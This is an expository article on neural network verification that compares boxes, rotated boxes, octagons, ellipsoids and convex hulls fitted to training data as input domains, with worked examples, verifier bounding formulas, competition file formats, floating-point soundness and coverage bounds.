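# Convex hulls, boxes and ellipsoids fitted to training data as input domains for neural network verification

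## Why a proof about a neural network needs a stated set of inputs

Neural network verification tries to prove statements about how a trained network behaves. Testing runs the network on a sample of inputs, but even a very large sample leaves out almost everything the network could receive. A proof covers every input in some set, including the ones nobody has tried, so someone has to specify that set before the proof can start. This is hard for a network that reads photographs or sentences, because the set that matters is something like "all the pictures this camera will ever take", which nobody knows how to define mathematically.

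One workaround is to fit a simple geometric shape around the training data and seek a proof that covers every point inside it. The shape, called an envelope here, may be a box, an ellipsoid or a convex hull, which is the smallest convex set containing the data points. The value of the proof depends on how well the envelope matches the inputs that the network receives in use.

### The query and its answers

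*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), describes the verification problem as checking whether f(x) is in Y for every x in X. Here f is the function that the network computes, X is the set of inputs to check, called the verification domain or the precondition, and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. A counterexample is an input in X whose output is outside Y. A verifier is a program that looks for a proof or a counterexample.

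For example, a network small enough to check by hand takes a single number x and has two hidden units. The first computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum, so the network computes the absolute value of x. Let X be the interval from −1 to 1.

Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 0.5. The input 0.8 is a counterexample, because its output is 0.8. If the property is instead that the output never exceeds 1.5, it holds, because the largest output on X is 1, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each unit cannot prove it. Each hidden unit ranges from 0 to 1, and the verifier does not track that the two units are never positive together, so it can only bound their sum by 2. It finds neither a proof nor a counterexample and returns "unknown".

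Splitting X at zero makes the proof work. On the right half, the second unit is always 0, so the output is at most 1. The same argument applies to the left half, with the units swapped.

The answer also depends on X. Widening the interval to run from −2 to 2 makes the second property false for the same network, because 1.8 is now a counterexample.

Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". It is complete if it also never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) divides methods by whether they are complete. Constraint-based methods turn the network and the property into a system of equations and inequalities and solve it exactly, so they are complete. Abstraction-based methods pass a whole set of inputs through the network in approximate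 form, as the range-tracking verifier did above, and are usually much faster.

Tools now combine the two families. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 round of the field's annual competition, computes fast approximate bounds and repeatedly splits the problem into cases. The number of cases can become very large, so a complete method is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks that each consist of a network, a precondition on the input, a condition on the output and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

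Verifiers often time out even on modest problems. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) took an image of a 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used the complete verifier Marabou to check, for each of the other nine digits, whether the network could classify any such image as that digit. Marabou found counterexamples for three digits and exceeded the ten-minute limit for the other six.

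### The whole pixel range, or small balls

The input set X is sometimes easy to state. Albarghouthi describes a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders based on a few inputs such as distance, angle and speed. Experts on the system could directly name a sensible region, in which the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and the aircraft itself is fast. Albarghouthi notes that even in this case the list of properties may miss corner cases, and a number of people in the field consider specification harder than verification.

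An image network has thousands of inputs or more, and no single pixel means anything, so the obvious choice for X is every possible image, with each pixel anywhere between 0 and 1. Most such images are meaningless noise. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) started with this full range for networks that turn camera images into driving information. The verifier always produced counterexamples, but experts rejected them because the images, some without any texture, were so far from anything a camera would see. The property might well have held on every real road. Sentences raise a similar problem, because a network receives them as lists of numbers, and an arbitrary list may not correspond to any sentence.

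One can instead keep the whole pixel range and change the property. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) studies properties that compare the network's outputs on two or more inputs, which can be stated without knowing the correct output at every point. The simplest candidate requires any two nearby images to receive the same label. This is far too strong, because small steps can connect any two images, so only a network that gives every image the same label would pass. The paper discusses repairs, such as an extra output by which the network marks inputs where it is not robust, so that noise images can be exempt. These properties are useful, but they do not replace a statement about correct behaviour on real inputs, because a network can give neighbouring images the same wrong label.

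Most work on image networks instead takes one image x₀ with a known label and lets X be the ball of all images in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than a small number ε. This ball is geometrically a cube, because the distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel. The property to prove is that the label stays the same for every image in X. In one benchmark from the 2025 competition, the images are small colour photographs made of 3,072 numbers each, and ε is 1/255, a single step of brightness.

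Such a ball fills less than one part in 10^6000 of the pixel range, but nearly all of that range is noise, so volume is a poor measure of coverage. A better measure is whether the next real photograph falls inside one of the balls.

Geng and colleagues found that balls around the MNIST training images covered 0% of the test images. In one example, the closest training image to a test image of a 1 was 0.5294 away. The network already had a counterexample at distance 0.2 from that training image, an altered 1 that it classified as an 8. Any provable ball around the training image must therefore have a radius below 0.2, which leaves the test image far outside it. The largest radius used in the 2021 competition was 0.05, and any two MNIST images of the same digit are further apart than that.

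Certifying neighbourhoods of known examples has been called "data as specification" and criticised as producing an overfitted specification. Like a model that has memorised its training examples, such a specification works on the known cases, but little or nothing carries over to new ones.

This objection seems right, with two qualifications. First, the zero is partly due to how distance is measured. Shifting a pen stroke sideways by one pixel turns some pixels from black to white, which puts the new image almost as far from the original as an image can be, although a human reader would hardly notice. Second, balls were a reasonable answer to the narrower question of whether someone could fool the network by tampering slightly with a given image. The objection applies when someone offers many verified balls as evidence about images that nobody has collected yet.

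### Drawing one region around the data

An envelope is between these extremes. It leaves out most of the noise in the full pixel range but, unlike a collection of balls, includes the space between the data points, where one might hope to find new inputs.

The idea is older than neural network verification. In 1994 Courrieu proposed that the domain of validity of a feedforward network, one that passes its input through successive layers without loops, is the convex hull of the points it learned from. Pelillo (1996), in *A Relaxation Algorithm for Estimating the Domain of Validity*, gives an account of that work and adds a further algorithm. Courrieu measured how far a new point y lies outside the hull and called the distance its exteriority:

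E(y) = min ‖λ₁x₁ + … + λₘxₘ − y‖, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₘ = 1.

The weighted averages of the learning points x₁ to xₘ make up their convex hull, and the exteriority of a point y is its distance from the closest point in the hull. If the learning points are the four corners (±1, ±1) of a square, the point (2, 0) has exteriority 1, (2, 2) has about 1.41, and anything inside the square has 0. Courrieu offered three ways to compute or approximate exteriority: gradient descent, a recurrent network that imitates gradient descent, and a sphere around the hull as a rough substitute for the hull itself.

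In Courrieu's experiments, the network's errors grew with exteriority. Low exteriority made large errors less likely but did not guarantee a correct answer. A proof could provide such a guarantee, since a verifier that succeeds on the whole hull rules out failures inside it.

Early work on input domains aimed to determine when to trust a network's prediction, not to prove properties of the network. *Method of Determining the Validity Range for an Artificial Neural Network* (1998), a European Patent Office patent first filed in 1994, notes that measurements often cannot cover a whole industrial process, so a network trained on them is valid for only part of it. In *A new approach to determine the neural network's domain of validity*, Schultz and Krebs (1999) complained that existing algorithms either took too much computation or grossly overestimated the domain. They put small spheres around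 the training points and merged them step by step into a few ellipsoids. Chemists who predict the properties of compounds from their structure used the same idea, called the "applicability domain", and OECD guidance from 2007 lists a clearly defined one among its requirements for such models. The simplest version is a box that runs from the smallest to the largest training value of each chemical descriptor.

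Maire (2000), in *On the convergence of validity interval analysis*, analysed a method that extracts rules from a network in the same form as the modern query: "if the input is in this box, the output is in that box". Cheng and colleagues later worked on a driving network developed by Audi. They built an envelope from the values that the training data produced inside the network and used it as the starting set for a proof. A monitor raised a warning whenever an input in operation produced values outside the envelope.

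### Coverage and excess

An envelope can include points that the data source never produces, or leave out points that it does. Suppose a source produces only points spread evenly over a ring in the plane, between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centre. With plenty of data, the convex hull is very nearly the full disc of radius 1.1, including the hole. The smallest axis-aligned box is a square with sides of about 2.2.

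Coverage is the probability that a new input from the operating distribution falls inside the envelope. For the ring, it is close to 1. It is slightly below 1 for the hull because new points can land in the small gap between a hull drawn around finitely many points and the true outer edge. Coverage depends on the source of the inputs as well as the shape of the envelope. If a recalibrated sensor later produced a ring between radii 1.2 and 1.4, the same hull would have zero coverage.

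Excess is the part of the envelope that real inputs do not occupy. The ring fills about a third of the disc, and the hole, which makes up the other two thirds, is excess. Nearly three quarters of the square is excess, because its corners are empty too. In this example, the source never produces points in the excess. With real data the boundary is less clear, and "do not occupy" needs a more careful definition.

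An input region that includes more than the real inputs can prevent a proof, but it never makes a finished proof false. Suppose the real inputs form a ring and the region is the disc that contains it. If a verifier proves the property for every point of the disc, the property also holds for every point of the ring. However, the network was not trained on any examples from the hole and may behave badly there. In that case the verifier returns a counterexample at, say, the exact centre, and the proof fails even though every real input is fine. A larger region can also loosen an approximate verifier's bounds, so that it returns "unknown" more often.

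If a real input falls outside the envelope fitted to the training data, the proof is still valid but does not apply to that input. Improving the verifier would not change this, because the theorem covers only inputs inside the envelope.

Making an envelope bigger improves coverage but makes the proof harder, as Geng and colleagues found with the regions they proposed in place of balls. They describe a digit by its activation pattern, a list of hidden units that are on, or off, for nearly all training images of that digit. The region is every image that matches the list. When they required each listed unit to behave the same way for all training images of the digit 1, the list was short and the region was large, containing 1,124 of the 1,135 test images of a 1. For four of the nine other digits, Marabou found images in this region that the network misread as that digit, even when searching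 only within 0.2 of one training image. Relaxing the requirement to 99% of the training images lengthened the list and shrank the region. Marabou proved that the network misreads nothing in the smaller region, but that region contains only 959 of the test images.

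## Fitting a box, hull or ellipsoid and passing it to a verifier

A shape that follows the data closely usually takes more work to fit, and fewer verifiers accept it. Six points in the plane are enough to compare the common choices:

(3, 3), (2, 2), (−2, −2), (−3, −3), (1, −1), (−1, 1).

Most of the training points lie along the diagonal, as readings from two correlated sensors would. In general there are N points, x₁ to x_N, with d coordinates each. Here N is 6 and d is 2.

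### Boxes

The min-max box runs from the smallest to the largest data value in each coordinate. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) uses such boxes to detect unfamiliar inputs while a network is running. Fitting a box takes O(Nd) operations, and checking whether a new point is inside takes O(d). For the six points, the box is the square from −3 to 3 in both coordinates, with area 36. It doesn't capture the correlation between the coordinates, so it contains corners such as (3, −3) that are far from the data. Each side depends on a single extreme value, so one faulty record can move a side outward by any distance.

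In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) worked on networks that classify sentences. They removed some of the empty corners by rotating the axes before fitting the box. They put the data in a matrix X, with one point per row, and computed its singular value decomposition, X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions, sorted by how widely the data spread along them. They then fitted an ordinary min-max box to XV, which contains the same points in the new coordinates.

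The decomposition takes on the order of Nd² operations when N is larger than d. A membership test takes about d² operations, because the new point has to be rotated before the comparisons. For the six points, the new axes run along the two diagonals. The box extends 3√2 from the centre along one and √2 along the other, so its area is 24.

Casadio and colleagues apply the decomposition to X directly, which measures spread from the origin. Subtracting the mean first measures it from the centre of the data, which matters when the data lie far from the origin. Here the mean is the origin, so the result is the same. Either way, the method finds directions of large spread rather than the smallest box, so the rotated box can be larger than the plain one. An outlier can stretch the rotated box and turn its axes.

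We can also tighten the plain box by adding bounds on the differences xᵢ − xⱼ between pairs of coordinates. If the sums xᵢ + xⱼ are bounded too, program analysts call the shape an octagon, because in the plane it has at most eight sides. In the example, x − y stays between −2 and 2, which cuts two corners off the square and leaves an area of 20. Bounding the sum doesn't reduce the area further.

Fitting an octagon takes on the order of Nd² operations, and testing membership takes on the order of d². The main obstacle is the number of coordinate pairs, which is 435 for 30 coordinates but about 4.7 million for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph. For images, one would therefore have to choose a few pairs, such as neighbouring pixels. An outlier moves only the bounds it violates, but a single bad coordinate can affect the bounds on d − 1 pairs.

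### Ellipsoids

The covariance ellipsoid uses the mean m of the data and the covariance matrix S, which is the average of (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ. It contains every point x with

D²(x) = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m) ≤ r².

D is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to directions in which the data vary less. Setting r to the largest value of D over the training points makes the ellipsoid contain them all. Fitting takes on the order of Nd² + d³ operations, and a membership test takes on the order of d².

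In the example, D² is about 2.08 at (3, 3), 0.92 at (2, 2) and exactly 3 at (1, −1). The largest value sets the radius, and the resulting ellipse has area 22.7. It extends 5.1 from the centre along the main diagonal, although the furthest data point in that direction is 4.2 away. The points (2, 2) and (−2, −2) influence the ellipse's shape even though they are well inside the ellipse.

The least-volume ellipsoid avoids this by giving the points unequal weights. Leonid Khachiyan's algorithm starts with weight 1/N on every point, which gives the covariance ellipsoid, and then repeats three steps:

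1. Compute the weighted mean and covariance, and the squared distance D² of every point.
2. Find the point with the largest D². Stop if this value exceeds d by no more than a chosen tolerance.
3. Move a fraction (D² − d) / ((d + 1)D²) of the total weight to that point, scaling the other weights down to make room.

The final ellipsoid is the set of points with D² ≤ d, where D² is computed with the final weights. In the example, the points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) tie for the largest distance in the first round, with D² = 3. Choosing (1, −1) moves 1/9 of the total weight to it, which raises its weight from 1/6 to 7/27. Over many rounds, the weights approach 1/4 on each of the four outer points and 0 on the two inner ones. The ellipsoid's area falls to 6π, about 18.8.

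Each round takes on the order of Nd operations if the program updates the inverse matrix instead of recomputing it, and the number of rounds grows roughly as d divided by the tolerance. Stopping early can leave some training points just outside the ellipsoid, but enlarging it slightly brings them inside.

A theorem of Fritz John limits how much larger this ellipsoid can be than the convex hull. In d dimensions, shrinking the ellipsoid towards its centre by a factor of d puts it entirely inside the hull. If the hull is symmetric about a point, a factor of √d is enough. The six points are symmetric, and shrinking their ellipse by √2 makes it touch all four edges of the hull from inside. In the plane this is a close fit. For images with 3,072 coordinates, the theorem allows a factor of 3,072, or about 55 in the symmetric case, so the bound is loose.

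### The hull has two different costs

The convex hull of the six points is a rhombus with corners (3, 3), (1, −1), (−3, −3) and (−1, 1). Its area is 12, a third of the square's. One can describe the hull by its flat sides, called facets, which here give the conditions |2x − y| ≤ 3 and |x − 2y| ≤ 3, or, as Courrieu does, by weighted averages of the points. Both descriptions define the same set, but they require very different amounts of computation in high dimensions.

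Casadio and colleagues ruled out hulls because constructing one from N points in d dimensions takes time of order N to the power d/2. That is the time needed to list the facets, and it is infeasible for 1,000 points in 30 dimensions, which would take about 10⁴⁵ steps. In *DeepHull*, Balestriero, Wang and Baraniuk ran an exact algorithm on 100,000 random points and found it impractical beyond nine dimensions.

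Testing whether a point z is inside the hull does not require the facets. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, wrote the test as a linear program, which standard solvers handle in polynomial time. The solver searches for non-negative weights λ₁ to λ_N that sum to one and give λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N = z. Such weights exist exactly when Courrieu's exteriority is zero. For (1, 0), the solver could return 1/3 on (3, 3), 1/6 on (−3, −3) and 1/2 on (1, −1). For (2, 0) there are no such weights, and the solver can prove this with a linear function that separates the point from the data. For example, 2x − y equals 4 at (2, 0) but never exceeds 3 on the six data points.

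The program has N unknowns and d + 1 equations, which is manageable for thousands of points in hundreds of dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues nevertheless reported that checking membership became infeasible above seven dimensions on their hardware. They presumably checked points against the facets of the computed hull, in which case the limit comes from using facets rather than from the membership problem itself.

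The hull needs no fitting to serve as the input domain for a proof, because the data points already define it. Duplicates and interior points are redundant, and one linear program per point can identify them, although few points are interior in high dimensions.

When there are no more points than dimensions, the hull is flat, like a triangle in three-dimensional space, and has no volume. Barbiero and colleagues point out that a new point will almost never land in it. The rotated box and the ellipsoid are flat too, because the box has zero width in directions where the points don't vary and the covariance matrix has no inverse. All three shapes need added thickness before they can contain new inputs.

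### Outliers, trimming and margins

Adding one stray point at (5, −5) to the six shows how sensitive the shapes are.

| Shape | Area for six points | Area with the stray point |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 12 | 36 |
| Least-volume ellipse | 18.8 | 72.6 |
| Octagon | 20 | 52 |
| Covariance ellipse | 22.7 | 122 |
| Rotated box | 24 | 72 |
| Min-max box | 36 | 64 |

The rotated box is now larger than the plain box, even though its axes have not moved. The covariance ellipse grows the most, more than fivefold, because the stray point shifts the mean, inflates the covariance and sets the radius. The hull is still the smallest shape because the others are all convex and contain the data, so they must also contain the hull. But it triples in size because it has to include the space between the stray point and the rest of the data.

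Trimming discards extreme data before fitting. When a box is trimmed by cutting the lowest and highest 1% of values in each coordinate, the losses add up across coordinates. With 30 independent coordinates, only about 55% of the points would remain. Ranking whole points, for example by Mahalanobis distance, and dropping the most distant 1% is safer because it keeps 99% of the data in any dimension. Someone should still review the discarded points, because the guarantee does not cover a rare but real input outside the envelope.

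Casadio and colleagues also shrink boxes because a box around one class of sentences may contain sentences of the other class, and then no network that classifies those sentences correctly can pass verification. For each unwanted sentence inside the box, their algorithm moves one side just past it, choosing the side that excludes the fewest wanted sentences. They acknowledge that close variants of the unwanted sentence may remain inside. If the network classifies those variants correctly, the proof still fails.

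Adding a margin makes the envelope larger, in the hope of catching new inputs that fall just outside it. Henzinger and colleagues widen each side of a box by a fixed amount or by a percentage, which takes O(d) time. A hull can be enlarged to include every point whose coordinates each differ by at most δ from those of some point in the hull. This also gives a flat hull some thickness.

Volume overstates how much harder a margin makes verification. Widening a 30-dimensional box by 10% in every dimension multiplies its volume by about 17, but widens the range of any linear function over the box by only 10%. Deciding how much margin the data justify is a statistical question about new samples.

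### Bounding one neuron on every shape

A verifier usually starts by bounding the first layer's pre-activation values. Each is a linear function a·x plus a constant, so the verifier must compute how large a·x can get on the shape.

On a box with centre c and half-widths r₁ to r_d, each coordinate can move independently to whichever end increases the result. The maximum is therefore

a·c + |a₁|r₁ + … + |a_d|r_d.

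Every point of a rotated box has the form x = c + Vy, where y lies in an axis-aligned box centred at zero. Substituting this into a·x gives the same formula with Vᵀa in place of a.

Every point of a covariance ellipsoid has the form x = m + Ly, where y has length at most 1 and LLᵀ = r²S. The dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so the maximum of a·x over the ellipsoid is a·m plus the length of Lᵀa, or a·m + r√(aᵀSa). The same formula applies to the least-volume ellipsoid, with its own centre, matrix and radius.

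For the hull, the value at a weighted average of data points is the weighted average of the values:

a·(λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N) = λ₁(a·x₁) + … + λ_N(a·x_N).

An average lies between the smallest and largest values that go into it, so each first-layer value has exactly the same range over the hull as over the training points. Computing that range takes one pass of the training data through the layer and doesn't require solving a linear program or finding the hull's facets.

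The octagon has no such formula, and in general its maximum requires a linear program. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, give a fast method for a box with extra linear constraints. To see how it works, take 3x − y on the square from −3 to 3 with the constraint x − y ≤ 2. For any β ≥ 0, adding β times the non-negative quantity 2 − (x − y) can only increase the function, so

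3x − y ≤ (3 − β)x + (β − 1)y + 2β.

The box formula bounds the right-hand side by 3|3 − β| + 3|β − 1| + 2β. This bound is 12 at β = 0, the same as for the plain box, and 8 at β = 1. No valid upper bound can be lower than 8, because the octagon contains the point (3, 1), where 3x − y is 8.

With one extra constraint, the best β is either 0 or a value at which one of the coefficients changes sign, so the method can find it by sorting those values. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. Stopping at any stage gives a valid bound, though it may be loose. Zhou and colleagues compared the method with the commercial solver Gurobi inside their verifier. The method took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds, with comparable accuracy.

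They also describe a variant that needs less computation and uses the constraints only to shrink the box. It would not shrink the box around an octagon fitted to data, because each side of the box touches a data point that satisfies all the constraints.

Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 3x − y − 7.5). It is off, meaning it outputs zero, wherever 3x − y is at most 7.5.

| Shape | Largest 3x − y | Off on the whole shape? |
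|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 6 | yes |
| Least-volume ellipse | 7.21 | yes |
| Octagon | 8 | no |
| Covariance ellipse | 8.25 | no |
| Rotated box | 10 | no |
| Min-max box | 12 | no |

The verifier can replace the neuron with zero on the hull and the least-volume ellipse, but it has to approximate the neuron or split into cases on the other shapes. A better verifier would not help, because the numbers are exact maxima. The neuron does switch on in the min-max box, for instance at (3, −3), where there are no data.

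Area does not fully determine the result either. The octagon gives a lower maximum than the covariance ellipse for this neuron, but for a neuron computing x − y, the octagon, the hull, both ellipses and the rotated box all give a maximum of 2. Adding a margin of δ in every coordinate raises the maximum on any shape by δ(|a₁| + … + |a_d|). For 3x − y and δ = 0.1, the increase is 0.4, which would be enough to make the proof fail for the least-volume ellipse but not for the hull.

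Verifiers based on linear bound propagation, such as α,β-CROWN, bound deeper neurons in a similar way. They work backwards through the network to find a linear function of the input that is always above or below the neuron's value, then compute the extreme value of that function on the input shape. Only this last calculation depends directly on the shape, so these verifiers could in principle use any of these formulas. The bounds are not exact for deeper layers, because the linear function only approximates the neuron's value.

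### Rewriting the shape as an extra layer

Most tools expect a plain box. A rotated box can be handled by adding a linear layer in front of the network that computes x = c + Vy. The verifier then checks the longer network on a plain box for y. If the original first layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the two layers merge into one with matrix WV, so a fully connected network does not grow. An image network grows more, because its first layer is usually a convolution with few weights, while V is a dense matrix with 9.4 million entries for a colour photograph of 3,072 numbers. Training the network on rotated data avoids the extra layer in the proof, but the deployed system must then rotate every input.

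An added layer can also replace an ellipsoid with a ball as the input domain. The layer computes x = m + Ly, where y ranges over all vectors of length at most 1. A tool that accepts only boxes must enclose this ball in the cube from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, which loses part of the benefit. For the least-volume ellipse of the six points, with L chosen along the ellipse's axes, the cube corresponds exactly to the rotated box, and the bound on 3x − y rises from 7.21 back to 10. In d dimensions the loss can reach a factor of √d.

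The semidefinite method of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas accepts an ellipsoid directly, because it describes the input set, the neurons and the desired property by quadratic conditions. An ellipsoid is a single quadratic inequality, whereas a box needs one for each coordinate. A neuron y = max(0, z) is equivalent to y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The method searches for multipliers that combine these conditions into a proof of the property.

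This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices that must have no negative eigenvalues. Its main matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit, so the computation required rises steeply with network size. If the search finds no suitable multipliers, the property may still be true.

For the hull, the added layer takes the coefficients λ as input and computes λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N, with the training points as its weights. This encoding doesn't use the hull's facets, but the verifier must enforce the constraint that the coefficients sum to one. A verifier that accepts only box constraints would let each coefficient range from 0 to 1 independently. In the example, it could then set the coefficients of (3, 3), (2, 2) and (1, −1) to 1 at once and bound 3x − y by 14, which is worse than the 12 from the plain min-max box, and with thousands of training points the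 bound would be useless.

Singh, Kumar and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs*, built a verifier for inputs of almost exactly this kind. Their simplex is the set of non-negative weights whose sum is at most one, not equal to one. Applied directly to the data points, it would add the origin to the hull. To get the hull itself, one can choose a data point x₁ as the starting point and write

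x = x₁ + λ₂(x₂ − x₁) + … + λ_N(x_N − x₁),

with non-negative weights that sum to at most one. Whatever weight is left over belongs to x₁.

Their main result is a tight description of a single neuron on such inputs. In terms of the hull, the output of max(0, w·x + b) at a weighted average of data points is at most the weighted average of its outputs at those points, because the function is convex. The graph of a convex function never rises above the straight line segment between two of its points.

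For example, the neuron max(0, 3x − y − 4) outputs 2 at (3, 3) and 0 at the other five points. The upper bound halfway between (2, 2) and (1, −1) is therefore 0, which is also the true value. The usual relaxation uses only the range of the neuron's input on the hull, −10 to 2, and gives an upper bound of 1.67 at the same point. The tighter description needs only one upper bound per neuron, while the corresponding description for a box can need exponentially many.

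For later layers, Singh and colleagues take the largest sum of a layer's outputs at any corner of the simplex as an upper bound on that sum, then rescale the outputs to fit in a simplex again. Evaluating their bound once takes two backward passes through the network, compared with one for CROWN.

None of their experiments used a hull of training data, but one used a similar input domain. It tested a network that classifies dishes from a photograph and a recipe, with the recipe represented by the average of its word vectors. To cover every possible recipe, the domain must include all weighted averages of the vocabulary's vectors, which form their convex hull, plus the origin. The method verified up to 25% more than the best earlier approach in the same time. This is encouraging evidence for the hull encoding, but a training set, unlike a vocabulary, can keep growing, and each point adds an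 input weight.

### What current tools accept

Kaulen and colleagues report that the rules of the 2025 competition allowed preconditions built from "and" and "or", and their example of a wide property is robustness over several boxes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, repeat that rule but describe a change in the underlying file format. The old format, VNN-LIB 1.0, had no formal grammar, so each tool had its own parser and accepted slightly different files.

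*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out its grammar, which includes sums, products and comparisons of input variables. Users can therefore write a rotated box or an octagon as a list of linear inequalities, and an ellipsoid as one quadratic inequality. A hull in weight form still needs an added layer, because the only free variables in the grammar are the inputs, hidden values and outputs of networks.

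A tool may not support every shape that a file can express. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the 2026 regular track came with a version 2.0 file, but tools fell back on the old version when they encountered a construct they did not recognize.

The tools also differ in the shapes they use internally. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, which are sets of the form c + λ₁g₁ + … + λ_p g_p with every λᵢ between −1 and 1. A rotated box is a zonotope whose vectors gᵢ are perpendicular. NNV, nnenum and n2v use star sets, which add linear constraints on the λᵢ and can therefore represent a convex hull exactly. Casadio and colleagues wrote in 2024 that every verifier accepts boxes but most do not accept zonotopes, and a box is still the only shape that one can safely assume a verifier will accept.

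Building part of a specification into the network is common. The competition's LinearizeNN benchmark compares a network's output with a linear function of its input. The old format could not express this comparison, so the benchmark adds a connection that carries the input through to the output, followed by a linear layer. A power grid benchmark includes sines and cosines in the network for a similar reason.

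Roy and colleagues object that the verified file is then no longer the file that runs in the product. The objection also applies to a layer added for an envelope, though such a layer is easy to inspect. Version 2.0 offers a cleaner solution for tools that support it, because users can declare the added layer as a separate network and require its output to equal the deployed network's input.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

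All of these formulas assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, whereas a deployed network computes with floating-point numbers and rounds after almost every operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of operations. In standard double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluated from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors and software libraries determine the order, which can vary from run to run.

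Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that this can invalidate a proof. Many verifiers account for their own rounding, so their bounds are correct for the ideal network with real arithmetic. The deployed network computes a different function, which the proof does not necessarily cover. Szász et al. tested eight verifiers on networks designed to behave differently depending on numerical precision or the order of addition. Every verifier missed the changed behaviour in some cases.

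These networks were designed to be malicious, and an honestly trained network would normally show much smaller differences. A proof can allow for those smaller differences by leaving a margin in the output, provided someone has bounded their size. A margin is not enough for a network from an untrusted source, because an attacker can make the difference as large as they want. Szász and colleagues argue that bound propagation can be sound for a deployed network if it reproduces the exact precision, rounding and order of operations, which requires a deterministic system. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness on ordinary processors, but these tests did not include PyRAT.

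Counterexamples have the same weakness. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told competition participants that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. The 2026 organisers check counterexamples with a fixed software setup and accept one whose output falls short of violating the property by at most 10⁻⁴, although such a result cannot overturn another tool's proof. They allow no tolerance on the input. Ladner and colleagues explain that even slightly relaxing the input region changes the problem, so one tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed one.

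This strictness matters for fitted envelopes because training points lie exactly on their boundaries. Rotating such a point and rounding the result can place it just outside the box, so the box needs a margin at least as large as the rounding error. The hull also requires weights that sum to exactly one. Ten weights stored as 0.1 do not, because 0.1 has no exact binary representation, so a checker without tolerance would reject them. Writing the hull with a starting point and weights that sum to at most one replaces the equation with an inequality, which rounded numbers can satisfy with some slack.

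## Measuring how many new inputs the envelope contains

A proof over an envelope applies to a new input only if the input lies inside the envelope, so users of the proof need to know how often new inputs do. For a box, a counting argument gives a lower bound on this frequency without test data.

### Counting the points that hold a box in place

Suppose that N training points and one new point are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the N + 1 points could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from a fixed source are exchangeable, but readings from a slowly drifting sensor are not.

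The new point falls outside the min-max box only if it is the smallest or the largest of all N + 1 points in at least one coordinate. Each point has the same chance of being the largest, so the new one is the largest with probability 1/(N + 1), and the same goes for the smallest. Ties only lower these chances. The new point is therefore extreme in a given coordinate with probability at most 2/(N + 1), and adding this up over d coordinates gives

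expected miss rate ≤ 2d/(N + 1).

The bound on the expected miss rate holds for any source, however the coordinates depend on one another. *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) fitted a box to 1,904 sentences, each represented by 384 numbers. The expected miss rate for this box is at most 768/1,905, or 40.3%, so its expected coverage is at least 59.7%. The box contained 74.26% of the test sentences of the same kind.

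The bound is loose because it counts a point once for every side of the box that the point lies beyond. If the 384 coordinates were independent, the expected coverage would be (1 − 2/1,905)³⁸⁴, or 66.8%. The measured coverage is higher, probably because an unusual sentence tends to be extreme in several coordinates at once. Only a quarter of the new sentences are outside the box, so if new sentences lie beyond 0.40 sides on average, those outside would average about 1.6.

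The six points used earlier to compare shapes show the same effect. Only two of them, (3, 3) and (−3, −3), touch the four sides of their box. Refitting the box after removing one of these two leaves that point outside, while removing any of the other four does not change the box.

A new point falls outside a box fitted to N points only if removing it would shrink the box refitted to all N + 1 points. At most 2d points can have this property. For the least-volume ellipsoid, the corresponding limit is d(d + 3)/2, the number of values that describe it (d for the centre and d(d + 1)/2 for a symmetric matrix). Its expected miss rate is therefore at most d(d + 3)/2 divided by N + 1.

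The argument fails for a rotated box whose axes come from the same training points, because the new point was not used to choose the axes. A new point is most likely to fall outside the box in directions where the training points happen to spread very little. In the experiment by Casadio and colleagues, the rotated box contained 54.90% of the same test sentences. This is below 59.7%, but sampling error and a slight difference between training and test sentences could explain the gap.

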